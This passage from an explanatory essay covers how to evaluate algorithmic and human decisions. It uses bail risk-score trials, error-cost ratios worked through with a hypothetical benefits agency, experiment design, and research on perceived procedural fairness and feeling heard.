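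Benefit claims have selective labels too. A later check may show that a paid claim was invalid, but the agency usually learns nothing more about a refused claim unless the claimant appeals. Suppose it could check only the claims it paid. The algorithm paid 580 claims, 40 of them wrongly, an error rate of 6.9%. The caseworkers paid 660, 90 of them wrongly, a rate of 13.6%. The caseworkers would look about twice as error-prone, and the comparison would omit the fact that they wrongly refused 30 fewer claims than the algorithm.

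*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares bail judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. When a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, no one can observe what that defendant would have done if released. The researchers can't assume that the defendant would have behaved like a released one with a similar file, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

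Their main way around this relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and treat as jailed the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 12 of the algorithm's 80 go on to commit crimes, compared with 16 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to jail.

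This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but it can only test the algorithm as an addition to a lenient judge. It doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. Researchers have to estimate those people's outcomes to simulate a complete release policy. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, such a policy cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These effects are large, but no court had tried the policy.

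### Aims the score leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered omitted payoffs, aims that matter to the decision-maker but do not count towards the score. A judge may care more about violence than about shoplifting, or may want to avoid widening racial inequities. An algorithm could then reduce total crime and still make decisions the judge would rightly reject.

To test whether judges were pursuing other aims, "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" examines outcomes that its algorithm was not built to predict. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while racial disparities also shrank. This is good evidence that judges were not giving up overall accuracy to reduce violent crime or racial disparities. It can't rule out aims that aren't recorded in the data, such as keeping a parent at home with her children.

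The law may also determine which aims count. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that Arizona and Iowa direct bail judges to consider both the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, while New York's statute concerns only missed court dates. If a defendant is certain to attend court but quite likely to steal something first, releasing him could be correct in New York and a mistake in Arizona, even with the same facts and outcome.

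Judges can still predict badly. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. But a low score on a single outcome could reflect either bad predictions or different aims, so researchers need to find out what the decision-maker was trying to achieve.

### Putting a cost on each error

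The agency can bring one omitted aim into its score fairly easily. If it thinks that leaving an eligible family without money is worse than paying someone who does not qualify, it can weight the two errors differently:

expected cost = (wrong refusals × cost of a wrong refusal) + (wrong grants × cost of a wrong grant)

Let a wrong grant cost 1 unit and a wrong refusal cost 3. Then, per 1,000 claims:

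System A (algorithm alone): 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220

System B (caseworker with the algorithm): 30 × 3 + 90 × 1 = 180

The caseworkers now do better, although they make 20 more errors. To find the point where the ranking changes, let r be the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a wrong grant. System A costs 60r + 40 and System B costs 30r + 90. They cost the same when:

60r + 40 = 30r + 90

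30r = 50

r = 5/3

If a wrong refusal is more than about 1.67 times as bad as a wrong grant, the agency should prefer its caseworkers.

| Cost of a wrong refusal, in wrong grants | System A | System B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | A |
| 5/3 | 140 | 140 | Equal |
| 3 | 220 | 180 | B |
| 10 | 640 | 390 | B |

With a ratio of 1, the formula simply counts errors. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measured performance only by overall accuracy, so they treated both kinds of error as equally serious, even if the researchers never consciously decided to.

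The ratio also affects how the agency should set up the algorithm. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being eligible. Refusing it has an expected cost of p × r, and granting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Granting is cheaper when:

1 − p < p × r, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a wrong payment and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the agency should pay every claim that is more than 50% likely to be eligible. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%.

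If engineers set System A to make as few errors as possible, it uses the 50% cut-off, so it is hardly fair to judge it by costs that call for 25%. With a lower cut-off, System A might make 25 wrong refusals and 95 wrong grants, at a cost of 25 × 3 + 95 = 170, and it would beat the caseworkers again. The caseworkers would also get different recommendations, so the agency would have to rerun the trial. It should therefore choose the ratio first, set the algorithm accordingly, tell the caseworkers, and then compare the two systems.

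A single ratio is still crude because it treats losing a £15 weekly top-up the same as losing a family's entire income. If most of the wrong refusals that caseworkers prevent concern small top-ups, the ratio for the average one may fall below the 5/3 threshold. The agency could instead weight each error separately and add up the weights, but it would then have many more weights to defend.

### Who should choose the ratio

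The ratio cannot be calculated, and several groups might claim the right to choose it. Engineers often choose it by default, because a program that minimises errors uses a ratio of 1 unless someone changes it. They know how to enter the number but have no special authority over what it should be. The agency's managers have more authority, but they also have a conflict of interest, because wrong grants come out of their budget while wrong refusals mostly harm claimants. Claimants know best what a refusal does to a household, but they do not have to fund wrong grants.

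The legislature that created the benefit has the strongest claim to make this choice, since it answers to both claimants and taxpayers. But laws rarely contain a number, so the choice usually passes to an administrator. In bail decisions, for example, some American courts give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A separate formula turns the score into a recommendation, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this formula takes account of a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. Whoever sets that tolerance is judging how bad a crime is compared with detaining someone unnecessarily.

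An agency that delegates the choice in this way should publish the ratio and let claimants object to it. Researchers can help by reporting the threshold at which the preferred system changes, as well as the result at their preferred ratio. Two people who give a wrong refusal weights of 2 and 10 disagree a great deal about benefits policy, but both should choose System B over the original System A. They need to resolve their disagreement only if one of them chooses a weight below 5/3.

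### Following decisions into the world

Imai and colleagues ran what they describe as the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effects on judges, measuring both the judges' decisions and what happened afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered each case as it arrived. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge made the decision and had a police officer's account of the arrest.

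The researchers recorded whether the judge demanded cash bail or released the person on a signature, a written promise to return. They also recorded missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. They chose both kinds of outcome because judges aim both to prevent misconduct and to avoid unnecessary harshness. If they had measured only how often judges agreed with the PSA, they would have treated its recommendations as the right answers.

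Their first analysis covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, each with a year of follow-up. These are the results:

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or behaviour. They found hints that it widened an existing gender gap by making judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores, but found no substantial effect on racial differences. The data include only 400 women, so these hints need confirmation from the full trial. The analysis also leaves out other conditions that judges can impose, such as monitoring and drug tests.

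Because judges' decisions hardly changed, these figures don't show whether following the PSA would have been better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. They count two errors: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. The second error can't be observed directly, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have acted if released on a signature.

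They found that randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge with and without the PSA anyway. Take missed court dates, and let N be the percentage of people who would attend court if released on a signature. N is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups, apart from chance, because the case number decided who went into which. Some of these people did get a signature release and did attend, and the rest faced unnecessary bail. In Imai and colleagues' data:

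- Without the PSA, 23.1% of people got a signature release and missed court, and 51.6% got one and attended. Unnecessary bail affected N − 51.6. The total error rate was 23.1 + N − 51.6 = N − 28.5.
- With the PSA, 23.3% got a signature release and missed court, and 51.1% got one and attended. The total error rate was 23.3 + N − 51.1 = N − 27.8.

Subtracting one total from the other cancels N, so the researchers can estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either one. The error rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher with the PSA, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise report no significant improvement from the PSA.

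The PSA increased the rate at which judges agreed with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). A study that used agreement as its outcome would have reported success, although the judges' decisions had become no more accurate.

Assessing the PSA alone is harder because a judge decided every case in the trial. In 9.4% of the cases that judges handled without the PSA, it recommended a signature release and the judge demanded bail, so the outcome of following the PSA is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, this range was enough to show that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw it. A large language model they tested as a replacement also did worse than the judge, but that result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence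 about current models.

These findings seem to conflict with the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found from an algorithm. Part of the reason may be that their algorithm could jail the same share of defendants as the judges but choose different people, whereas the PSA was harsher than the judges. In cases that judges decided without the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judges demanded it only 25.2% of the time. If an unnecessary bail demand counts as much as a missed court date, a harsher system will lose many points for unnecessary bail. Imai and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a jurisdiction considers misconduct serious enough. The algorithms and places also differed, so neither study shows whether algorithms in general beat judges.

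*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) reports a randomised trial with workers who decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. An agency that investigates less will also discover less maltreatment, so its own findings would be a poor outcome measure. Grimon and Mills instead counted child injuries in hospital records, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Injuries fell by around 30% when workers had access to an algorithm's risk score.

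Hospital injuries are a much closer measure of what a child protection service is for than agreement with a label, but they leave out most neglect and emotional abuse, as well as the distress that an investigation can cause. The workers always made the final decision, so the trial shows the effect of the algorithm assisting them and can't show whether the algorithm alone would have protected children better.

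The benefits agency could run a comparable study by randomly assigning claims to System A or System B and recording rent arrears or evictions six months later. This would take longer and cost more than checking files, but it would cover refused claimants as well as paid ones and would not depend on the auditors' wage file.

### When a study can call people's decisions flawed

Many experiments go beyond comparing scores and conclude that people rely on AI too much, or that their decisions are biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that this requires a standard of what a good decision would have been, given what the person knew. They use the example of deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. One of their scoring rules is as follows:

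| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

If the chance of a delay is p, booking has an expected score of 0.5(1 − p) − p, or 0.5 − 1.5p. Not booking has an expected score of −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p, or −0.5 + 1.3p. Booking is better when p is below 1 ÷ 2.8, about 36%. Someone who sees a 40% chance of delay and does not book has made the best decision, even though the flight will probably leave on time. A researcher who checked only the outcome would mark most of these decisions as wrong.

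According to Hullman and colleagues, participants must have enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Researchers should tell them:

- what they can choose and what the possible outcomes are;
- how each combination of choice and outcome will score;
- how likely the outcomes are, or enough about how the AI's predictions relate to them to calculate this.

Researchers should also judge answers by the scoring rule they gave participants, unless they ask for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. They should compare participants' scores with the best achievable score, which is usually below 100% because the outcome is uncertain.

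Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. The survey ends in 2021, so newer studies may do better, but it includes much of the early evidence on over-reliance.

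A careful experiment can still fall short, as Hullman and colleagues show with a hypothetical version of a common design. In it, 500 people each consider 20 flights and decide which to book. They see details of each flight, the AI's prediction and how confident the model is in that prediction. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time. Participants start with $10 and lose $0.50 each time they book a flight that is delayed or decline one that is on time. Half of them also see an explanation of the prediction. This group follows wrong advice more often than the other half, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

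The design meets the first two requirements, since participants know their options and what each error costs. It fails the third because participants have not been told how often flights are delayed, and it is unclear whether the confidence figure takes account of what the AI predicted. Suppose 20 of every 100 flights are delayed. The AI predicts a delay for 20 flights and is right about 10 of them, and it predicts that 80 will be on time and is right about 70. Its overall accuracy is the stated 80%, but only half of its delay predictions are right. A participant who knows only the 80% figure cannot tell this.

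The outcome measure can also count good decisions as over-reliance. If every prediction had an 80% chance of being right, and participants had no other useful information, their best strategy would be to follow the AI every time. An ideal participant would then follow wrong advice on about 4 of the 20 flights. To demonstrate over-reliance, the researchers would need to show that people followed wrong advice more often than that. Hullman and colleagues suggest telling participants clearly that the confidence figure is the chance that the prediction for that particular flight is correct. Participants could then work out the chance of a delay.

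A well-specified experiment can also help show why people make bad decisions. They may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, fail to adjust their beliefs properly, or hold the right beliefs and still choose badly. Each problem calls for a different remedy. For example, a clearer display will not help someone who reads it correctly and then ignores the consequences of a wrong choice.

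Some researchers deliberately leave details out of their experiments because people outside the lab also decide without a stated scoring rule and draw on their own experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants in an experiment don't have the same goals as people booking their own flights. Participants will fill in the gaps differently, and the researchers won't know which problem each person was solving. This is a convincing reason not to call their decisions bad, but the experiments are still useful. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised study without these details can show that an AI changed people's accuracy.

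In the agency's trial, caseworkers made 50 more wrong grants than the algorithm, but this doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. If the agency never told them how bad each error was, they may have assumed that a wrong refusal was three times as bad as a wrong grant. They would then have been right to pay any claim with more than a 25% chance of being eligible, and many of those wrong grants would have been good decisions given what they knew at the time.

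## Measuring whether people judge the procedure fair

A claimant can receive the right decision and still think the agency treated her unfairly, perhaps because nobody asked about her circumstances or because the letter gave no reasons. Error counts, however weighted, do not measure this perception, so researchers ask people to rate the procedure, using questions that psychologists first developed for courts and workplaces.

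### Where the questions come from

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes. They distinguished process control, a party's control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, from decision control, a party's control over the result. A claimant who chooses her documents and explains them in an interview has a good deal of process control, even though the caseworker has all the decision control. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want process control largely because it helps them get the result they want.

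In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, listed six rules by which people judge a procedure:

- consistency: it treats similar people alike, and does so over time;
- bias suppression: the decision-maker has no prejudice or personal stake;
- accuracy: it uses correct information;
- correctability: there is a way to change a wrong decision;
- representativeness: it takes account of the concerns of the groups it affects;
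- ethicality: it respects basic moral standards, for example by not relying on deception.

Tom Tyler's research on courts and other authorities found that people care how an authority treats them even when this has no effect on the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review this work in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and explain that a chance to speak matters because it acknowledges someone as a member of the community with a story of their own. Litigants who think the procedure was fair are also more likely to accept the decision and recognise the court's authority, so an agency has practical reasons to care about fairness ratings.

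### Turning the rules into a scale

In 2001 the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt combined these ideas in a 20-item scale that covers four kinds of justice. Many later studies borrow from it.

| Kind of justice | Number of items | Sample items, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 7 | Could you express your views? Did the procedure use accurate information? |
| Distributive | 4 | Does the result reflect what you contributed? |
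| Interpersonal | 4 | Did the decision-maker treat you politely and with respect? |
| Informational | 5 | Did the decision-maker explain the procedure thoroughly and candidly? |

Two of the procedural items, on expressing views and influencing the result, come from Thibaut and Walker. The other five follow Leventhal's rules, though representativeness has no item of its own. People rate each item from 1 ("to a small extent") to 5 ("to a large extent"), and researchers average the ratings for each kind of justice.

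Two refused claimants might answer the procedural items like this:

| Item | Claimant 1 | Claimant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Could express views | 1 | 3 |
| Had influence over the result | 1 | 3 |
| Consistent | 5 | 4 |
| Free of bias | 4 | 4 |
| Accurate information | 4 | 3 |
| Could appeal | 5 | 4 |
| Ethical | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The averages are the same, but the first claimant thinks she had no say at all. The agency would miss this if it asked only whether the procedure was fair overall. It should ask about each part separately and publish the answers for each item alongside the average.

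Before averaging items, researchers check that people answer them consistently. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the answers rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1. For example, if six items each have a variance of 2 and their average correlation is 0.63, the item variances add up to 12 and the total has a variance of about 50, so alpha is 6/5 × (1 − 12/50), or 0.91.

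Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report a high Cronbach's alpha for a six-item scale. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.9 excellent. But one item is about whether the process will lead to great hiring decisions, and another is about whether it will make mistakes. Someone who expects the algorithm to be accurate could answer all six favourably without having thought much about fairness. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but researchers still have to work out what that is.

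### Whether the style of explanation matters

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, adapted questions from this tradition to algorithmic decisions. Their participants read about people whom an algorithm had refused a loan or a promotion, charged more for car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight or locked out of a bank account. Each case came with no explanation or with one of four kinds:

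- input influence: how much each fact counted for or against the person;
- sensitivity: how much each fact would have to change to alter the result;
- case-based: a similar person from the algorithm's training data and what happened to them;
- demographic: figures for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

Participants then rated five statements on a 5-point scale: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that it considered appropriate factors, that it was fair, and that the person deserved the result. The statement about agreement came first because, in early tests, people had treated the questions about justice as another way of asking whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers also dropped Colquitt's question about expressing one's views because people found it hard to apply to an invented case and a computer.

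In the first online study, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. Style made little difference, with significant effects only on whether people judged the loan process fair (p = 0.046, which would not be significant after correction for multiple tests) and whether they judged the factors appropriate (p = 0.001). In the second study, 65 people saw the same applicant receive four refusals, each with a different style of explanation. The styles differed clearly, and case-based explanations did worst, most consistently against sensitivity explanations. An agency that asks a panel to compare four draft letters may therefore find a clear favourite that makes no difference to a claimant who receives only one letter.

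Ratings of the process and the result were also hard to separate. The correlation between "the process was fair" and "the person deserved this" was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for the same two kinds of justice in a 2001 review of 45 studies of human organisations. When Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people, one called the computer "rude" and another complained that there was no sense of negotiation. These comments suggest that the question the researchers dropped was about something people do miss when a computer decides.

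In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested how both information and control affect fairness ratings. In their laboratory study, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not raise ratings on its own, and explaining the allocation had mixed effects. Letting the group adjust the allocation raised ratings consistently. This gave the group what Thibaut and Walker call decision control, which a benefits agency can hardly give its claimants. The agency can instead offer them process control or a right of appeal.

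### Explanations, oversight and appeals

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, human oversight and appeals together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online application for a loan, for either a home or a holiday, was refused. Half the participants saw an explanation listing the weight of each factor and what would have changed the result. Half read that a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever its confidence was low. A third of participants read that Kim could not contest the refusal, a third that she could object and send new information to the same system, and a third that a different person would decide again from the original information.

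Participants rated 12 items on a scale from −3 to 3: four on informational justice, seven on procedural justice (Colquitt's items, some reworded) and one on overall fairness. Because the researchers had preregistered 11 hypotheses, they required p-values below 0.0045 (0.05 ÷ 11).

Explanations raised informational ratings and accounted for about 22% of the variance in them, after allowing for the other factors. The right to contest raised procedural ratings and accounted for 14%. Human oversight had no detectable effect (p = 0.95), and the data were about seven times more likely under no effect than under an effect. Procedural ratings predicted overall fairness much more strongly than informational ratings did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27).

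The individual items make the benefit of appeals look less impressive. By far the largest effect was on correctability, the item that asks whether Kim could appeal. If an appeal raises that answer by 3 points and changes nothing else, the seven-item average still rises by 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Participants were partly just confirming that they had read about the appeal. Their ratings of Kim's voice and influence rose too, but stayed below zero:

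| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | Cannot contest | New information, same system | New decision by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim influenced the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The researchers did not register these item-level comparisons in advance, so the results are better treated as leads than as firm findings. They still give an agency reason to be careful about claiming that an appeal form gives claimants a voice.

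Colquitt's items can also miss things that matter to people judging an algorithm. When Yurrita and colleagues asked an open question about what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, even though oversight had not changed their ratings. Another 47 mentioned that leaving humans out could make the process quick, which would let Kim look for a loan elsewhere, but the scale has no item about speed.

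### A hearing before an AI judge

The robot court experiments compare human and AI decision-makers directly. In the first, which Chen and colleagues ran in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was a simple flowchart that people could follow or a process too complex to describe. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

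Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on a single item from 1 to 7. They answered separate questions about whether the decision-maker had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, how often it would be right, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments.

| Change | Effect on the fairness rating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
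| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.66 to −0.28 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.11 to +0.49 |
| Understandable reasoning instead of not understandable | +0.31 | +0.11 to +0.50 |

The effects did not differ detectably between the refund, bail and sentencing cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that an agency or court could offset the "human-AI fairness gap" by giving the algorithm better procedures. If the effects add up, an algorithm with a hearing and understandable reasoning would score 0.30 + 0.31 − 0.47 = 0.14 points above a human who offers neither. But hearings raised ratings for human judges too, and the algorithm would still be about half a point behind a human who offers both. The offset therefore matters most where the realistic alternative is a human with poor procedures, such as a rushed caseworker who decides from the file.

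In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of its lower rating than beliefs about voice or about whether it understood John. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the experiment did not vary those beliefs at random. If this explanation is right, fairness ratings partly measure how accurate people assume a system to be. An agency that adds accuracy and perceived fairness would then count some of the same thing twice, and publishing the algorithm's error rate might change its fairness rating even if the procedure stayed the same.

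### Adding a person to the algorithm

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested human-in-the-loop decisions in two experiments with 7,651 participants in all. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Having a human consult the algorithm fully closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among White and conservative participants, and partly closed it among Black liberals.

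It did so even when the human hardly checked anything. NJB's seminar notice *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* describes an experiment in this research that varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, both for judges working alone and for judges with an algorithm. The 2026 paper warns that this insensitivity to how much the human checks invites "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

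Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges in procedure and personal treatment, but rated human-AI decisions much like human ones. Oversight made no difference to Kim's loan, but there the bank employee looked only at cases where the algorithm was unsure, while the judges had the final say in every case. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may sort decision-makers into "human" and "not human", and that an algorithm that decides first counts as not human.

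The loan study may also have been too small to find a difference. It had enough people to detect a gap of about half a standard deviation, but the gap in the 2022 robot court experiment was only about a quarter of one, which the loan study could easily have missed. Wang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from telling people that staff would consider the algorithm's decision case by case (a gain of 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, with a standard error of 0.11).

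The 2026 results show how people react to decisions attributed to AI, but not whether a particular current model can run a fair hearing.

The agency could exploit the same reaction by adding a caseworker to System A, giving her ten seconds per claim and expecting her to approve every decision it makes. The system would still refuse 60 eligible claimants out of 1,000, but if claimants responded like the participants in the 2026 experiments, its fairness ratings would rise to about the level of a human decision.

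To guard against this, researchers can include a nominal reviewer as a separate condition and tell some participants how long the reviewer spends and how often she changes the result. If ratings don't fall when participants learn that she changes nothing, the ratings aren't evidence that the review is worth having. The agency should also publish, next to any fairness rating, how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers correct, so that readers can see whether the two rise and fall together.

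### People rate a procedure higher when they win

Wang and colleagues measured how much the result affects fairness ratings. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the organisation had built the algorithm and how often it made mistakes for different groups. Each then received a pass or a fail that was supposedly based on their work history but was actually random. The researchers revealed this at the end.

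Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, and ratings fell whether they had expected to pass or fail. Some workers saw an algorithm with error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and of 0.7% for White workers and at least 5.8% for every other racial group. Others saw nearly equal error rates. This serious bias against whole groups lowered the fairness rating by only 0.41 points, less than half as much as failing did.

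This could distort a comparison between the agency's two systems. System A grants 580 claims out of 1,000 and System B grants 660. Suppose that successful claimants give either system 5 out of 7 and refused claimants give either system 4:

System A: 0.58 × 5 + 0.42 × 4 = 4.58

System B: 0.66 × 5 + 0.34 × 4 = 4.66

System B scores higher only because it pays more people. The difference is small, but it is already about a quarter of the effect of a hearing in the robot court experiment, and it would grow if one system paid far more people than the other.

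The best remedy in an experiment is to assign the result at random, as Wang and colleagues did. Another option is to give everyone the same result. Binns, Yurrita, Chen and their colleagues all used cases with unfavorable results. That choice makes sense because people who lose are most likely to want reasons, but it means their studies provide little evidence about how successful applicants judge a procedure.

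An agency can't hand out benefits at random, so the claimants refused under System A differ from those refused under System B. System A refuses 420 people, 60 of them wrongly (14%), while System B refuses 340, 30 of them wrongly (9%). If people who know they qualify are angrier about a refusal, refused claimants will rate System A lower even when its letters and interviews are just as good. The agency can avoid much of this bias by randomly assigning claims to the two systems and asking claimants about interviews and forms before anyone knows the result. It has to wait until after the decision to ask about the reasons for it, and should report those answers separately for granted and refused claims.

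### Readers of invented cases

Most of these participants were judging what happened to a fictional person. Those in the robot court experiment did not face the 15-year prison sentence themselves, and the question about voice asked them to guess what John felt. Only 78% of those who read that John had a hearing, and 76% of those who read that he had none, remembered this correctly afterwards, so the experiment may understate how much a hearing matters to people who attend one.

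Invented cases can keep participants' own interests from influencing their answers, which is partly why Yurrita and colleagues wrote about Kim in the third person. Wang and colleagues instead made the decision appear to be about the participants themselves. They also required everyone to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, which is an easy way to reduce careless reading.

The most reliable way to learn what claimants think is to assign them at random to one system or the other and then survey them. They can report whether anyone read their evidence, whereas Binns and colleagues' participants could neither ask for a human review nor appeal. But claimants may worry that a low rating will count against them, so someone outside the agency should collect the answers. The agency also needs to check who doesn't reply, because the average rating will be too high if angry claimants throw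 the survey away.

### Perceived fairness and standards of fairness

All these scales measure what people think of a procedure, not whether it meets a standard of fairness, such as a legal right to put one's case to an impartial decision-maker. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out that research on procedural justice describes how ordinary people experience fairness without assessing whether they are right.

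Some philosophers of law would reject certain procedures even if participants rated them as fair. Lon Fuller, for example, held that adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions because it lets the affected party take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If an AI judge cannot respond to reasons, its hearing fails Fuller's test even if every participant rates it 7 out of 7 for fairness.

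The agency can use many of the same rules to collect both kinds of evidence.

| Rule | What to ask claimants | What to check in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could you put your side? | Did the caseworker read the statement before deciding? |
| Consistency | Did the agency apply its procedure consistently? | Do identical claims get the same decision from different caseworkers? |
| Bias suppression | Was the procedure free of bias? | Does the decision change when only the name on the file changes? |
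| Accuracy | Did the agency use correct information? | Does the wage file match the payslips? |
| Correctability | Could you appeal? | Do wrong decisions get corrected, including those nobody appeals? |

Answers in the middle column are the right evidence for questions about experience and acceptance: whether people found the interview disrespectful, whether they would trust the agency with another claim, and whether they are likely to accept a refusal. Claimants are the best judges of whether they found the interview disrespectful. They are poorly placed to judge consistency because most see only their own case, and they can't report errors in wage files they have never seen.

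Checks of the procedure are the right evidence of whether the agency meets its obligations to claimants. They can reveal a bias that nobody has noticed, but they can't show whether people know about their rights or feel able to use them. This matters because even a sound right of appeal does little for a claimant who thinks the form is designed to trick them.

Evaluators can also check the two kinds of evidence against each other. If ratings track the quality of a procedure, they should fall when people learn that something is wrong with it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ratings did fall when the algorithm was biased, and fell further when the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked. An agency that cared only about its ratings would therefore have a reason to publish less. In the 2026 court experiments, ratings barely changed with how carefully the judge reviewed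 the case, so they are a poor guide to whether a human review is genuine.

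## Measuring whether people feel heard

A claimant writes on her form that her employer has cut her hours, so her last payslip overstates what she now earns. She has voice if the agency lets her tell this to whoever decides her claim. She feels heard if she believes that someone took in what she said, and a warm automatic reply may give her that belief even when nobody has read the form. She is heard if someone did take it in, and she has influence if it changed the decision. A caseworker may take the cut hours into account and still refuse the claim because of her savings, in which case she was heard but had no influence.

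The fairness scales include questions about voice and influence but none directly about listening, so an agency that wants to know whether claimants feel heard needs another instrument.

### The feeling heard scale

Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, reviewed research on relationships, healthcare, organisations, law and communication, and found that none of it treated feeling heard as a concept of its own. They defined it as having five components. The first is voice, here meaning the speaker's sense that she can say what she wants. The listener supplies attention, empathy and respect. The last is common ground, which means that the two people understand each other.

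The researchers wrote three statements for each component and added a central one, "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". They then asked 194 Dutch adults to recall an online conversation in which they had felt heard, or one in which they had not, and to rate all 16 statements from 1 to 5.

They tested whether the five components were distinct using factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying qualities can explain the way answers rise and fall together. A five-factor model fitted acceptably, but the correlations between the factors ranged from 0.69 to 0.99. People who felt respected nearly always felt attended to as well, so five separate scores would have been mostly redundant.

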